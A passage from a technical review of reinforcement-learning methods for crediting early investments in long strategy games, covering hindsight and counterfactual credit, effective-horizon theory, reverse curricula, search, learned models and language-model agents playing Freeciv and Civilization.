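Hindsight methods start from the outcome and estimate how likely each action was to have come before it. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) trains a network to estimate $h(a \mid s_t, s_{t+k})$, the probability that the agent chose action *a* in state $s_t$, given the state it reached *k* steps later. Dividing by the policy's own probability gives a weight for each later reward:

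$$Q_\pi(s_t,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r(s_t,a) + \sum_{k\ge1}\gamma^k\,\frac{h(a\mid s_t,s_{t+k})}{\pi(a\mid s_t)}\,r_{t+k}\right]$$

Suppose the agent founds a city in 10% of openings and builds a unit in the rest, but 30% of the games that reach a certain wealthy position began with the city. Rewards from that position are then multiplied by 0.3/0.1 = 3 when valuing the city and by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 when valuing the unit. If the position is equally likely after either choice, both weights are 1 and its rewards don't affect the comparison.

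The original experiments used small illustrative tasks, and *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning *h* from limited data as an open problem. Strategy games add another problem when the later map still shows whether the agent founded the early city. In that case *h* is 1 or 0, and the formula reduces to averaging the returns of the games in which the agent founded the city, which removes none of the noise.

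The method can also condition on the return instead of a state, but the same sample-size calculation applies. If the agent chooses each opening half the time, about 51% of its wins will begin with the better one, and distinguishing 51% from 50% takes about 10,000 wins.

In *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) try to separate skill from luck by giving the critic a learned summary $\Phi_t$ of what happened after the decision. In the simplest form of their method, the advantage is $G_t - V(s_t,\Phi_t)$. If a rival collapsed for reasons unrelated to the agent, the critic predicts a win, and the early city gets little credit for it. If the summary explained three quarters of the variance in results, each option would need 1,250 games instead of 5,000.

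The summary must contain no information about the agent's own action, because otherwise the critic subtracts the effect it should measure. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the extreme case, where the summary is the action itself, so no other action could have produced it. Few later events in a Civilization-type game are free of such information, since a rival may attack because the agent left its new city undefended.

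### Counterfactual Shapley credit

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, measure the effect of an action by replaying the episode. For any set *Z* of the agent's actions, let $f(Z)$ be the observed return minus the return of a replay in which the policy chooses the actions in *Z* afresh. The credit of action *t* is the average of

$$f(Z\cup\{t\}) - f(Z)$$

over all sets *Z* of other actions, with every size of set counting equally. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among its contributors. The replay keeps the original luck as long as it stays in the same states with the same actions, and draws new luck after it departs from them. Shared luck cancels in the difference.

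In their first test, the first of 100 actions leads either to a branch where the last action decides the reward or to one where a coin toss does. They compared the method, built into PPO, with ordinary PPO, RUDDER, synthetic returns, and hindsight and counterfactual credit, among others. Without noise, several of these matched or beat the method. When noise with a standard deviation of 3 was added to every reward, the method succeeded more often than all of them. State-based hindsight credit failed even without noise, because both branches end in the same observation.

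In the second test, the agent moves along a chain and at each step can either take a small reward that ends the episode or continue towards a final reward worth about twice as much. Every run started with one successful episode in memory, so the agent did not have to discover the final reward. The performance of all the older methods had collapsed by the time chains reached 15 steps. The new method, which also replays important stretches of past play more often, still learned on chains of up to 25 steps, though less reliably on the longest ones. It used 16 replays per episode and needed fewer episodes but more simulated steps in total.

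Those chains are very short compared with a city's 1,200 steps. In a strategy game, founding a city changes the state at once, so the replay almost immediately loses the shared luck and most of the noise reduction.

### Explanations from a language model

All these methods learn what causes what from the agent's own games. Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, take it from a language model instead. Their explanatory world model gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a record of the episode and asks which earlier events plausibly contributed to each outcome, with a weight between 0 and 1 for each. A program drops the weak candidates and divides the reward *m* among the rest:

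$$m_c = m\,\frac{w_c}{\sum_{c'} w_{c'}}$$

It can repeat the step for each of those events, so that reward moves back along a chain of causes. The total never changes.

The main test used Crafter, a small survival game in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools. Corcoll and colleagues added up the rewards for technological achievements and gave the agent the total only when the episode ended, after at most 150, 300, 500 or 1,000 steps. They compared three versions of a PPO agent with a recurrent network, one unmodified, one with their reward redistribution, and one with LaRe, a 2025 method in which a language model designs features of the play and a trained network turns them into rewards.

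| Agent | Result in Crafter |
|---|---|
| PPO | close to random play at every length |
| LaRe | some learning, with no improvement from longer episodes |
| Explanatory world model | close to LaRe at 150 steps, about twice its return at 1,000 |

The paper doesn't report the number of seeds or the training budget for this test. The test also shows less about investments than the episode lengths suggest, because it redistributed reward only one step back in the chain of causes. In a published example, an episode's 4 points came from collecting wood, making a sword and collecting stone. Going back one step returned the points to those three achievements, which largely undid the delay that the experimenters had introduced. Placing a table and making a pickaxe, which made later achievements possible, received credit only at the second step.

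The explanations also depend on what the language model already knows. In a film-recommendation test, the method did worse when Corcoll and colleagues hid the items' names. Freeciv is well documented, so a language model could probably explain that early cities led to later technologies. Its general knowledge may still mislead it about a particular position, since untrained language models recognised at most about a third of scoreboard traps.

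Assigning a reward to the wrong action can harm learning even if the total reward stays the same, because PPO evaluates an action by the rewards that follow it. For example, a defence on turn 80 might be decisive for a victory on turn 200. If the model attributes the victory to a city founded on turn 10, the reward moves to turn 10 and the defence gets no credit for it.

GRPO, a common method for training language-model agents, gives every action in an episode the same credit for the outcome, but agents now often receive credit step by step. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that giving equal credit becomes unstable as interactions lengthen. It instead groups actions by meaning and compares the agent's usual actions with those from successful episodes. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each step's return by a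 weight that rises when the environment's feedback shows progress and falls after replies such as "Nothing happens" or a run of failures. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method solved 95.3% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, against 92.7% for the best earlier method, but it completed fewer purchases than that method in the WebShop test. Such feedback stops an agent from repeating useless commands, but it can't show whether a city is a better choice than a unit, because both orders succeed.

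### Remembering an event and crediting it

Remembering early observations and crediting early decisions for late rewards are separate abilities, so giving a network a longer memory may not solve the problem of late rewards. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines a measure for each. A task's memory length is the number of recent observations the agent needs to predict what comes next. Its credit assignment length is the number of steps it takes, in the worst case, for the best action to earn more total reward than any other action.

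One experiment used two versions of a maze with a long corridor and a fork at the end. In the passive version, the agent sees at the start which way to turn at the fork. It has to remember this until the end, but any wrong step in the corridor is slightly penalized at once, so the credit assignment length is 1. In the active version, the sign showing which way to turn is one step to the left of the start. The agent must first step away from the corridor to read it, and that step is rewarded only at the fork.

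| Agent's network | Passive maze (memory) | Active maze (memory and credit) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, a recurrent network | faltered from 250 steps | failed at 250 steps |
| Transformer | succeeded up to 1,500 steps | failed at 250 steps |

The transformer could remember for far longer than 250 steps and regularly reached the fork, so its failure came from being unable to credit the first step for the later reward. Transformers with more layers did better up to about 100 steps, but not at 250. The networks were small and learned by Q-learning with bootstrapped targets, so the 250-step limit need not apply to PPO with long returns.

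In the running example, the city's rewards overtake the unit's after 46 turns, or 460 steps at ten actions a turn. This is the credit assignment length of the choice between them. The memory length can be close to 1 because the city stays on the map. A larger memory therefore gives little help to an agent that neglects cities, though it may help one that forgets where it saw a good site.

### Small tasks and full strategy games

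None of these experiments used a full strategy game.

| Method | Where its developers tested it |
|---|---|
| Value transport | Rooms with keys, doors and coloured squares |
| RUDDER | Three artificial tasks and 52 Atari games |
| Synthetic returns | Small grid tasks and two Atari games |
| Hindsight and counterfactual credit | Mostly small tasks that isolate the problem |
| Counterfactual Shapley credit | Chains of up to 100 steps |
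| Explanatory world models | Crafter, a word-combination game and recommendation |
| Step-level credit for language agents | Text tasks of up to 50 steps |

The Generals.io agent learned to make investments that pay off slowly by training with PPO over about 55 million games, enough for 5,000 per option. A designer with only a few hundred games can't teach an agent to do this by redistributing rewards alone.

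Before adopting any of these methods, the designer can train a network on logged games to predict the final outcome, then plot its prediction turn by turn in games left out of training. If the prediction rises when a player founds a good city, the designer can use the changes in prediction as rewards, as RUDDER does. If the prediction stays flat until the city is large, the network has not learned what a new city is worth, and the agent first needs more games in which new cities grow large.

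## Giving the agent experience of investments that pay off

The value of an early investment depends on how well the agent plays afterwards. In the running example, the city yields 0.2 points a turn because its owner defends it, puts its citizens on good land and builds useful things there. A poor player might get only 0.02 points a turn from the same city. Even with γ = 1, the city is then worth 100 × 0.02 − 2 = 0 points, while the unit is still worth 3. An agent that plays this badly is right to avoid cities, but it then gets no experience from which to learn to use them.

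Changing the discount doesn't remove this cause, since the calculation contains no discount. A better critic doesn't remove it either, because even a perfectly accurate one would estimate the city's net contribution as 0 under the agent's current play. Q-learning is a partial exception because its target is computed as if the agent will take the best known action at every later step. It can combine good city management from different games, but only if the agent has tried each of the right actions at some point.

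A city becomes worth more than the unit once the agent earns more than 0.05 points a turn from the city, a quarter of what a good player earns. Training then reinforces founding cities, and the extra practice raises the income further. If the agent earns less than that, training discourages founding cities and the agent never learns to use them well. Luck in the early games could therefore lead two runs with identical settings to very different results.

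In Freeciv, expansion begins with a loss that only competent play recovers. *Comparing Knowledge-Based Reinforcement Learning to Neural Networks in a Strategy Game* (Nechepurenko, Voss and Gritsenko, 2019) explains that every settler removes a citizen from its home city, which then works less land and produces less. More cities do not always mean more total output, so an agent has to learn when to stop expanding as well as when to start.

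### A race over a mountain

*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) gives a small example of the same problem. A racer chooses between a forest trail and a ridge trail. The forest trail gives a 75% chance of success whatever the racer does next. The ridge trail forks, with one branch leading to certain success and the other into a chasm. A racer who picks branches at random succeeds on the ridge only half the time and does better in the forest, but one who knows the way always succeeds on the ridge.

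Some agents favour each action according to how often it led to success in earlier play. After one round of learning from random play, such an agent always takes the right branch at the fork, but it chooses the ridge only 40% of the time, because that choice still reflects how badly it used to play there. Retraining it on its own games by the same rule gradually corrects this, raising the share to 47% after the second round and 54% after the third.

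Karwowski and Douglas prove that repeated retraining leads to the best policy if the original policy gives every action some probability. The proof uses exact probabilities, but a real agent has to estimate them from its games. If it founds a city in one game out of 1,000, it may see too few well-run cities for retraining to begin correcting its policy.

### When random play is a good guide

This problem doesn't arise in every game. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, looked for properties that separate the environments deep reinforcement learning can solve from those it can't. They collected 155 deterministic environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels of the Procgen benchmark and 33 on small grid worlds. Episodes lasted 10 to 200 steps, and the agent had 3 to 18 actions to choose from. A program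 listed every state, so they could calculate exact values for any policy, including one that acts at random. They trained PPO in each environment for 5 million steps.

PPO's success was closely linked to whether the actions with the highest values under random later play were also the best under perfect later play.

| Are the best actions under random play optimal? | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
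|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77% of the environments with this property and 29% of those without it. This is a correlation, and environments without the property may also be harder in other ways, but it fits the explanation that agents learn best when an investment pays off even if they play poorly afterwards. In the running example, the property fails if random play earns only 0.02 points a turn from a city.

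Many of the remaining environments need only a little lookahead. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a simple algorithm that tries every sequence of *k* actions, finishes *m* games at random after each, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average. With *A* actions to choose from and *T* steps in a game, planning a whole game this way takes $T^2 A^k m$ steps. They define the effective horizon as the exponent when this cost is written as a power of *A*:

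$$H = \min_k\,(k + \log_A m_k) \qquad \text{cost} = T^2 A^H$$

where $m_k$ is the number of random games that gives at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy.

The effective horizon is how far ahead the agent must search before the results of random play rank its options correctly. It depends on the game and its rewards, and is unrelated to the discount horizon, which is a setting of the agent. Delaying rewards does not by itself lengthen the effective horizon. If every correct action earns a point, the effective horizon is short, and it is just as short when the game awards all the points at the end. If only one exact sequence of actions earns anything, the effective horizon is about as long as the game.

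Suppose a city becomes productive after three correct orders, each chosen from ten options. If the orders come right after the city is founded, a search of four steps, or 10,000 sequences, is enough to reveal the city's value. If they are spread over 20 turns of ten actions each, the search has to cover about 200 steps, which is impossible.

Using the effective horizon, Laidlaw and colleagues could tell in 86% of the environments whether PPO would succeed, compared with 63% using the standard worst-case formula. They could also use the effective horizon to rank the solved environments by training time fairly well, with a correlation of 0.81.

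### Later tests

*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up, added chance to the same 155 environments by repeating the agent's previous action 25% of the time. In more than half of them, an agent could still earn at least 95% of the best possible return by always choosing the action that would be best if all later actions were random. The study also tested SQIRL, an algorithm that explores at random, learns the values of random play with a neural network, and looks at most five steps ahead. SQIRL solved 69 environments, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN. It solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. In six full-length Atari games, it beat both in three and lost to both in two.

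Karwowski and Douglas ran an independent but much smaller test on 140 random environments with 4 to 122 states. They measured how far an agent's choices conflict with its own later play. This measure correlated modestly with how often random play pointed to the wrong action (0.40) and with an estimate of the effective horizon (0.24), and both correlations were statistically clear.

In some tasks, knowing how well random play does after each action is always enough to choose well. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves this for deterministic tasks in which every choice opens a separate branch and the only reward is a pass or fail at the end, such as a language model writing out the solution to a mathematics problem. In these tasks, the value of an action under random play is the chance of reaching a correct solution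 by choosing randomly from then on. If that chance is above zero, a correct solution can still be reached, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest value stays on branches that contain one.

Games like Civilization don't meet these conditions. Opponents and chance can turn a winnable position into a loss, so the agent has to compare probabilities of winning. Expanding might win 60% of games when the rest of the game is played well and 10% when it is played badly, while a cautious opening wins 30% either way. An agent that judges openings by the results of random play would then prefer the wrong one, even if it is rewarded only for winning.

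### Starting near the end

In a reverse curriculum, the designer starts training from positions near the end of a recorded game and moves the start earlier until the agent plays from the opening. In the running example, the agent would begin on turn 100 with a mature city and learn to earn 0.2 points a turn from it. By the time it faced the choice on turn 0, it would value founding the city at 18 points instead of 0.

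*Backplay* (Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues, 2018) tested this with PPO. The method needs only the positions from one reasonably good game, without the player's moves, and an environment that can start from any of those positions. In mazes of 24 × 24 cells, the agent received a reward only at the goal and a small penalty for each step. The recorded routes were ten steps longer than necessary. The table shows how often the trained agents reached the goal in 100 mazes.

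| Training | By a shortest route | Within five steps of the shortest |
|---|---|---|
| From the usual start | 0% | 0% |
| From random points on the recorded route | 49% | 98% |
| From the end of the route backwards | 54% | 99% |
| From random walks starting at the goal | 49% | 69% |

The recorded positions clearly helped. Their order hardly affected the final result, although using them in reverse order sped up learning. No version coped with mazes it hadn't trained on.

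Order mattered much more in Pommerman, a game in which four players try to blow each other up with bombs. The agent received 1 point for winning and −1 otherwise, and its opponents were copies of a program that had won a competition. Training began within the last 32 steps of recorded games and moved back in stages, roughly doubling the distance each time, up to the 800-step limit. The agent learned to beat its opponents soundly, while agents that started at the opening or at random points learned almost nothing. Recordings of a player who had finished second also worked. After training on 100 maps, the agent won 416 of 1,000 games on ten new ones, where four equal players would each win about 250, but its success rate ranged from 18% to 85% across maps.

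In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) used a similar method on an Atari game known for its rare rewards. Their agent scored 74,500 points, the highest published result at the time. They also show, in a simple model of the problem, that training time grows exponentially with the number of states between rewards under standard methods, but only with the square of that number when the agent starts from recorded positions.

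Freeciv's built-in players could supply the recordings, since only positions are needed. Liu and colleagues already train their Freeciv agent from late positions, as described above. The Generals.io agent's training used a related curriculum that moved the players' bases further apart.

The choice of recordings limits what the agent learns. Resnick and colleagues describe a maze where the recorded player missed a shortcut near the start. An agent trained backwards from the end of that recording spends most of its early training on the long route and may find the shortcut later than an agent trained normally. Likewise, an agent trained on recordings of a player who never owned more than two cities would learn to run two cities well but have little reason to found a third.

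Starting training from positions in an expert's recorded games can leave the agent unprepared for the positions it reaches on its own. If every recorded position on turn 80 has eight well-defended cities, the agent learns to manage an empire that its own openings never produce. When the starting point moves back to turn 10, the agent builds three exposed cities instead, and neither its policy nor its critic has been trained on such a position. Mixing in positions from the agent's own games can reduce this risk.

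Moving the start back too quickly also causes trouble, but Resnick and colleagues found no harm in staying at one stage too long, apart from the extra time. Before training includes the decision to found a city, it is sensible to measure how much the agent earns from a city it already owns. In the running example, that must be more than 0.05 points a turn, or training will teach the agent to avoid cities.

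### Learning from human games

An agent trained first by imitation can play the later parts of a game competently from the start of reinforcement learning. AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program, learned to predict the moves in recorded human games before it began reinforcement learning. An agent trained this way on Freeciv would start with some ability to defend and develop a city, so founding one could benefit it even in its first games.

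The recordings must cover the whole game for this to work. Suppose an agent copies only the openings of strong players. It founds cities as they do, but the cities earn it 0.02 points a turn and units earn more. Reinforcement learning then removes the good opening because the agent can't yet make use of it.

The effective horizon can be used to estimate how much a pretrained policy will help. In 82 of their environments, Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO from policies pretrained on either human play or similar environments. They recalculated the effective horizon using the pretrained policy instead of random play to finish the games, and the new value accurately predicted the change in training time. The imitated play has to be good enough to rank the agent's options correctly, which is a lower standard than playing well.

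Imitation needs the players' moves as well as the positions, and it can leave the agent with habits that are hard to improve. In the maze experiment, an agent trained to imitate the recorded routes reproduced them perfectly, including their detours. Resnick and colleagues failed in every attempt to improve it with rewards. They suggest that it had learned nothing about positions off the recorded routes. Later training can also erase good habits. The earlier Generals.io agent learned from strong human players, then became over-aggressive in self-play. To guard against such losses, AlphaStar's training penalized the agent for moving too far from human play, but such a penalty also preserves human mistakes.

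### Choosing among complete strategies

A designer can also leave most of the game to an existing program and let the agent choose only the overall strategy. *High-level Reinforcement Learning in Strategy Games* (Amato and Shani, 2010) applies this approach to Civilization IV, whose built-in players imitate historical leaders with different priorities. Every ten turns, the agent picked one of four personalities (George Washington, Frederick II, Mahatma Gandhi or Genghis Khan), and the game's own program played the next ten turns with that personality.

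This shortens a game to at most 46 decisions for the agent and means that a competent player manages every city from the first training game. Amato and Shani used γ = 0.9, which would make the agent extremely short-sighted if it applied to single actions. Applied once every ten turns, it gives a discount horizon of 100 turns, and the city in the running example is worth about 8 points, well above the unit's 3.

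The agent saw only how it compared with its opponent in population, land and military power, and how much land remained free. Each of these four facts had three levels, giving 81 possible states, few enough to store the values in a lookup table. The reward was the agent's lead in score at each decision. Amato and Shani trained each agent for 50 or 100 games against one opponent, then tested it in 500 more. The table shows the share of games won.

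| Starting leader and opponent | One personality throughout | Random switching | Best trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frederick against Washington | 54.1% | 51.2% | 61.6% |
| Gandhi against Genghis Khan | 73.1% | 77.6% | 87.4% |

The best agent in both pairings trained for 100 games and learned a model of how the game changes, which it used for extra practice between decisions. Plain Q-learning improved less, and against Washington its advantage over a single personality could have been chance. In the second pairing, even random switching beat Gandhi's own personality, so part of the gain came simply from having other strategies available.

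A hundred games is very little training, but the approach that makes this possible also limits how well the agent can play. The agent can combine the four personalities but can never do anything that none of them would do. If all four build too few cities, no amount of training will correct that. The experiment was also limited to two players on a small map, with an opponent whose strategy never changed.

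### Combining the rules of several experts

Giving the agent more strategies to choose from raises the best performance it can reach. For *Playing a Strategy Game with Knowledge-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Voss, Nechepurenko and colleagues watched experienced Freeciv players explain their decisions aloud and wrote down the strategies of eleven of them as rules. Each expert's set contained between 486 and 755 rules, about 440 of which were common to all the sets. A program following just one expert's rules could beat the built-in players in most games.

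They then put all the rules into one program and used reinforcement learning to decide which to follow when several applied. The program sorted game situations into 185 types and, for each type, averaged the results of games in which it had used a given rule. Defeats scored lower than wins, and each turn subtracted 1 point, so faster wins scored higher. The program learned without discounting or bootstrapping.

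Training took 600 games of 8 to 12 hours each. The trained agent then won all 110 games against the single-expert versions. Its wins took 287 turns on average, compared with 291 for wins by the fastest expert version. In one published example, it changed its target number of cities during the game. It began with about 11, following an expert who kept the number low, later expanded to more than 30 like another expert, and finally founded cities without any limit. No single expert's rules contained this sequence.

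The agent needed only 600 games to learn when to expand because it never had to learn how to run a city. But collecting the knowledge of how to run one took people a lot of work, and the rules apply only to Freeciv. Every game also used one of five fixed maps with fixed starting positions, so the perfect record is only weak evidence of how the agent would do on a new map.

A designer can restrict the agent's choices to a single kind of decision. Amato and Shani describe an earlier Civilization IV agent that chose only where to put new cities, while the game's own program did everything else. In games shortened to 50 turns, the agent learned to place up to two cities better than the built-in player, but it needed more than 2,000 training games. Its state consisted of the coordinates of existing cities, so what it learned applied to only one map.

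### Letting the agent learn its own longer actions

Researchers have also tried to shorten the chain of decisions by using options. An option is a small policy with rules for when it may start and when it stops, such as "escort this settler to the river and found a city". The agent chooses among options as it would among single actions. A designer can write options by hand, or the agent can learn them, for example by treating frequently visited states as subgoals and practising how to reach them.

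Learned options need the least human knowledge, but they depend on experience that a short-sighted agent lacks. An agent that has hardly ever owned a third city has no recorded route to one, and its most frequent subgoals will involve units. The evidence so far is also discouraging, since learned longer actions brought no gain over plain PPO in the robot tasks where hand-chosen zones helped. The hierarchical policies that worked for long robot tasks learned their subgoals from large sets of recorded play, which already contained routes to distant states. For a strategy game, the designer could learn options from the games of players who expand, so that the agent can choose to found and develop a city before it has learned to do so on its own.

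## Adding search, learned models and language models

An agent that undervalues new cities can still choose well if it looks ahead before it moves. It simulates the turns that would follow each option, adds up the rewards along the way, and uses its value estimate only for the last position. In a game without chance or opponents, a search *d* steps deep gives each action the value

$$\hat Q_d(s_t,a_t) = \max_{a_{t+1},\dots,a_{t+d-1}}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\gamma^k\,r_{t+k} + \gamma^d\,V(s_{t+d})\right]$$

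This has the same form as an n-step return, except that the later actions are the best the search can find, not the ones the agent happened to play.

In the running example, with γ = 1 and one step per turn, a critic might give a city no value until it starts to produce on turn 20, and the correct value from then on. A one-turn search then values the city at −2 and the unit at 3. With the same critic, a search that reaches turn 20 values the city at −2 + 20 = 18, so the agent founds it. If the critic gives cities no value at any age, the search counts only the income within its horizon, and the city overtakes the unit only after 46 turns.

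Searching that far is rarely possible. With just two options per turn, there are about a million lines of play over 20 turns and 70 trillion over 46. A real turn offers far more options. In the Civilization II experiments described below, a player had about 18 units with 15 possible actions each, which gives about 10²¹ combinations in a single turn.

Monte Carlo search plays a limited number of sample continuations, called roll-outs, and averages their results instead of listing every possible line of play. But the roll-outs need a policy to choose the later moves, and if that policy leaves cities undefended, founding a city will look like a mistake. Roll-outs that stop before the end of the game also need an estimate of how good their last position is.

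### Monte Carlo search with the game manual

*Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2012) applied this method to Civilization II, using Freeciv as the simulator. The program played two-player games on a small map against the built-in AI. Before each turn it ran 500 roll-outs of 20 turns and rated the final position of each by the ratio of its own score to the opponent's. A 100-turn game therefore required a million simulated turns, which took about three hours on a desktop computer. The program learned action values from the roll-outs but discarded them after each turn, because they did not help with later positions.

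One version also used the official manual, which contains advice such as building cities on plains or grassland beside a river. For each possible action, a neural network picked the most relevant sentence and marked which words described an action and which described a situation. The program learned from the roll-outs alone which sentences were useful.

| Version | Won within 100 turns | Won in full-length games |
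|---|---|---|
| Linear value estimate, no manual | 17.3% | 24.8% |
| Neural network, no manual | 26.1% | 31.5% |
| Neural network, manual with its words shuffled | 40.3% | no result |
| Neural network, manual | 53.7% | 65.4% |

The shuffled manual contained no advice, yet it accounted for about half of the improvement in the 100-turn games, perhaps because it gave the network more features. The real advice mattered most in the opening. A version that used the manual for only the first 50 turns won 53.3% of its games, almost the same share as the version that used it throughout.

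Every version learned to rush, developing basic technologies, building an army and attacking the opponent's cities as soon as possible. Branavan and colleagues explain that maximising the score favours the quickest way to win, which against this opponent is a rush. They add that their program chose each unit's action independently, so it could not learn plans that need several units to cooperate. The short roll-outs probably contributed too, since they end after 20 turns, before the city in the running example produces any income. McInroe also notes that the experiment allowed only one type of victory.

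Rushing won most games here, so it was not necessarily short-sighted. The experiment shows that search can make an agent much stronger without giving it any reason to make slow investments.

### Planning with a learned model

Search needs a simulator, and Freeciv could serve as one because it can save and reload positions. If a game is too slow for search or can't restore a position, the agent can learn a model that predicts the result of each action.

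DeepMind's MuZero (2019) learned to predict only what its search used, namely the reward, the value of the position and the likely next moves. It matched AlphaZero, which searches with the true rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record across 57 Atari games. In the board games, MuZero learned its value estimates from the final results, so the value network, rather than the search, handled much of the long delay between moves and results. A learned model can't predict a reward the agent has never received, and MuZero scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare.

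DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses its model to simulate stretches of play about 15 steps long and trains an actor and a critic on them. It was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human recordings, a task that takes thousands of steps. Its critic had to estimate the value of everything beyond the 15 simulated steps. The agent also received a reward for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond, so it didn't have to learn from the diamond reward alone.

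Neither program's original tests included a Civilization-type game, where the model would also have to predict rivals the agent can't see. Errors in a learned model accumulate from step to step, much as bootstrapping errors do, so simulating many steps is not automatically better than simulating a few and ending with a good value estimate.

### CivRealm's language agents

A language model offers another way to look further ahead, because the text it was trained on includes information about the game. At the end of their CivRealm paper, Qi and colleagues suggest combining the adaptability of reinforcement learning with the reasoning of language models. They also built two agents using only a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, without further training on the game.

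In the first, BaseLang, a separate copy of the language model controls each unit. Each copy receives a description of the surrounding 5 × 5 tiles, writes out its reasoning, and either consults the manual and past records or picks an action. The second, Mastaba, adds an adviser that reviews the whole nation each turn and sends suggestions to the copies in charge of units and cities. These copies also get a summary of the surrounding 15 × 15 tiles.

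Each agent played 50 games, five on each of ten maps. Mastaba grew faster and reached higher scores than BaseLang. In one published example, Mastaba had explored and settled more land by turn 113 than BaseLang had by turn 210. Qi and colleagues think BaseLang expanded slowly because it lacked an overall view. No part of it was responsible for deciding that the nation needed more cities.

Mastaba's growth also exposed it to pirates earlier, because Freeciv sends them against a player whose score passes a certain threshold. Mastaba failed to defend itself, and in some games BaseLang survived longer. GPT-3.5-turbo is now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence about current models, but they show that general knowledge of Civilization was not enough to make an agent expand quickly or protect what it had built.

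### Strategy from a language model, moves from the game's own AI

*Vox Deorum* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of playing Civilization V differently. Once a turn, a language model sets the strategy by choosing the type of victory to aim for, the next technology and policy, and how much weight to give to priorities such as offence and making money. The improved built-in AI of Vox Populi, a community-made extension of the game, then moves the units and runs the cities. As in the earlier Civilization IV agent that chose among four leaders' personalities, a competent program manages every city from the first game.

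One study compared two open-weight language models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.6, with the built-in AI's strategy module in 2,327 complete four-player games. About 97% of players survived under each of the three. After adjusting for the strength of each civilization, GPT-OSS-120B's win rate was 2.7 percentage points lower than the built-in module's, and GLM-4.6's was 1.6 points lower. Neither difference is statistically clear, but the data don't rule out a true gap of about six points.

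Even so, the language models played differently from the built-in strategist. GPT-OSS-120B spent far more time pursuing conquest and less on science, diplomacy and culture. It changed strategy 34 times per 100 turns and GLM-4.6 did so 14 times, compared with 52 for the built-in strategist. Persistence can help an investment pay off, but Chen and colleagues also describe it as stubbornness. The models sometimes chose a strategy meant for winning wars while they were losing one, and collapsed sooner as a result.

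The same team's *CivBench* tested seven language models in 307 games with eight players each. None consistently beat the built-in strategist, whose rating is set at 1500 Elo. The best combination, Kimi-K2.5 with a second model writing its briefings, reached 1503, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without briefings reached 1497. Briefings raised Kimi-K2.5's rating by 67 points but lowered Sonnet 4.5's by 99. A weaker model wrote all the briefings, which may explain why they did not help every model.

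Chen and colleagues also included a player that chose technologies and policies at random and left the other strategic settings at neutral values. It reached a rating of 1339, so the built-in strategist would finish ahead of it only about 72% of the time. The program that carries out the moves evidently determines much of the result, which limits how much a better strategist can improve it. The language models made most of their changes of victory type when their chance of winning was already low, so they were reacting to trouble more than preparing for it.

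These experiments don't show whether a language model would found enough cities. The model can raise the weight on expansion, but the built-in AI decides when to produce a settler and where to send it.

### Short-term goals that protect slow investments

SAGA uses language models to choose the moves as well. Jin and colleagues designed it around the observation that a model given one long description of the whole game tends to deal with whatever is urgent. Their planner writes separate plans for technology, government, diplomacy, cities, expansion and the military, and six controllers carry them out. A program turns map coordinates into statements about distance, direction and threats, and the planner requests only the details it needs. Every six turns, the system checks its short-term goals and sets new ones.

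They compared SAGA with five other planning methods, including Mastaba, which they rebuilt around the same language model (Doubao-Seed-1.8) and the same controllers. Each method played ten games of up to 150 turns on one map. They then removed parts of SAGA one at a time. The table gives averages at turn 150. Its first row shows the highest average on each measure, so it combines results from several methods.

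| Version | Score | Technologies | Military | Cities | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the five other methods | 47.8 | 13.3 | 35.9 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| SAGA | 60.7 | 13.4 | 59.3 | 8.9 | 16.3 |
| Without map statements | 45.3 | 12.3 | 38.3 | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| Without requests for details | 30.9 | 9.4 | 30.0 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Without short-term goals | 45.1 | 5.9 | 67.5 | 9.4 | 5.9 |

Only the lead in buildings was statistically clear against all five methods. On score, SAGA's lead over the two strongest could still be chance.

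The last row is the most informative about short-sighted play. Without its goals, SAGA had a slightly larger army and as many cities, but fewer than half the technologies and about a third of the buildings. Jin and colleagues found that it abandoned lines of research and switched production before buildings were finished. A building provides no benefit until it is complete, so an agent that reconsiders everything each turn can do most of the work on one and gain nothing. A goal with a deadline a few turns away keeps the agent working on the same project.

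The other methods also neglected buildings, although they read text. Optimus-2, for example, averaged 35.9 on the military measure but built fewer than two buildings on average. SAGA itself built too large an army, which Jin and colleagues list as a limitation. They suggest 150 turns are too few to balance every trade-off.

SAGA can also analyse each game afterwards and write advice for the next. Over five games on the same map, its score rose from 57 to 90. With the same addition, two other methods rose from 31 to 81 and from 35 to 80, but a third fell from 23 to 17. Each result comes from a single sequence of games with large random swings, so the exact gains are uncertain. SAGA also did better in its fifth game than in its first on three other maps. Five games are very few by the standards of reinforcement learning, but SAGA can apply a written lesson such as "change government earlier"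 in the opening of the next game.

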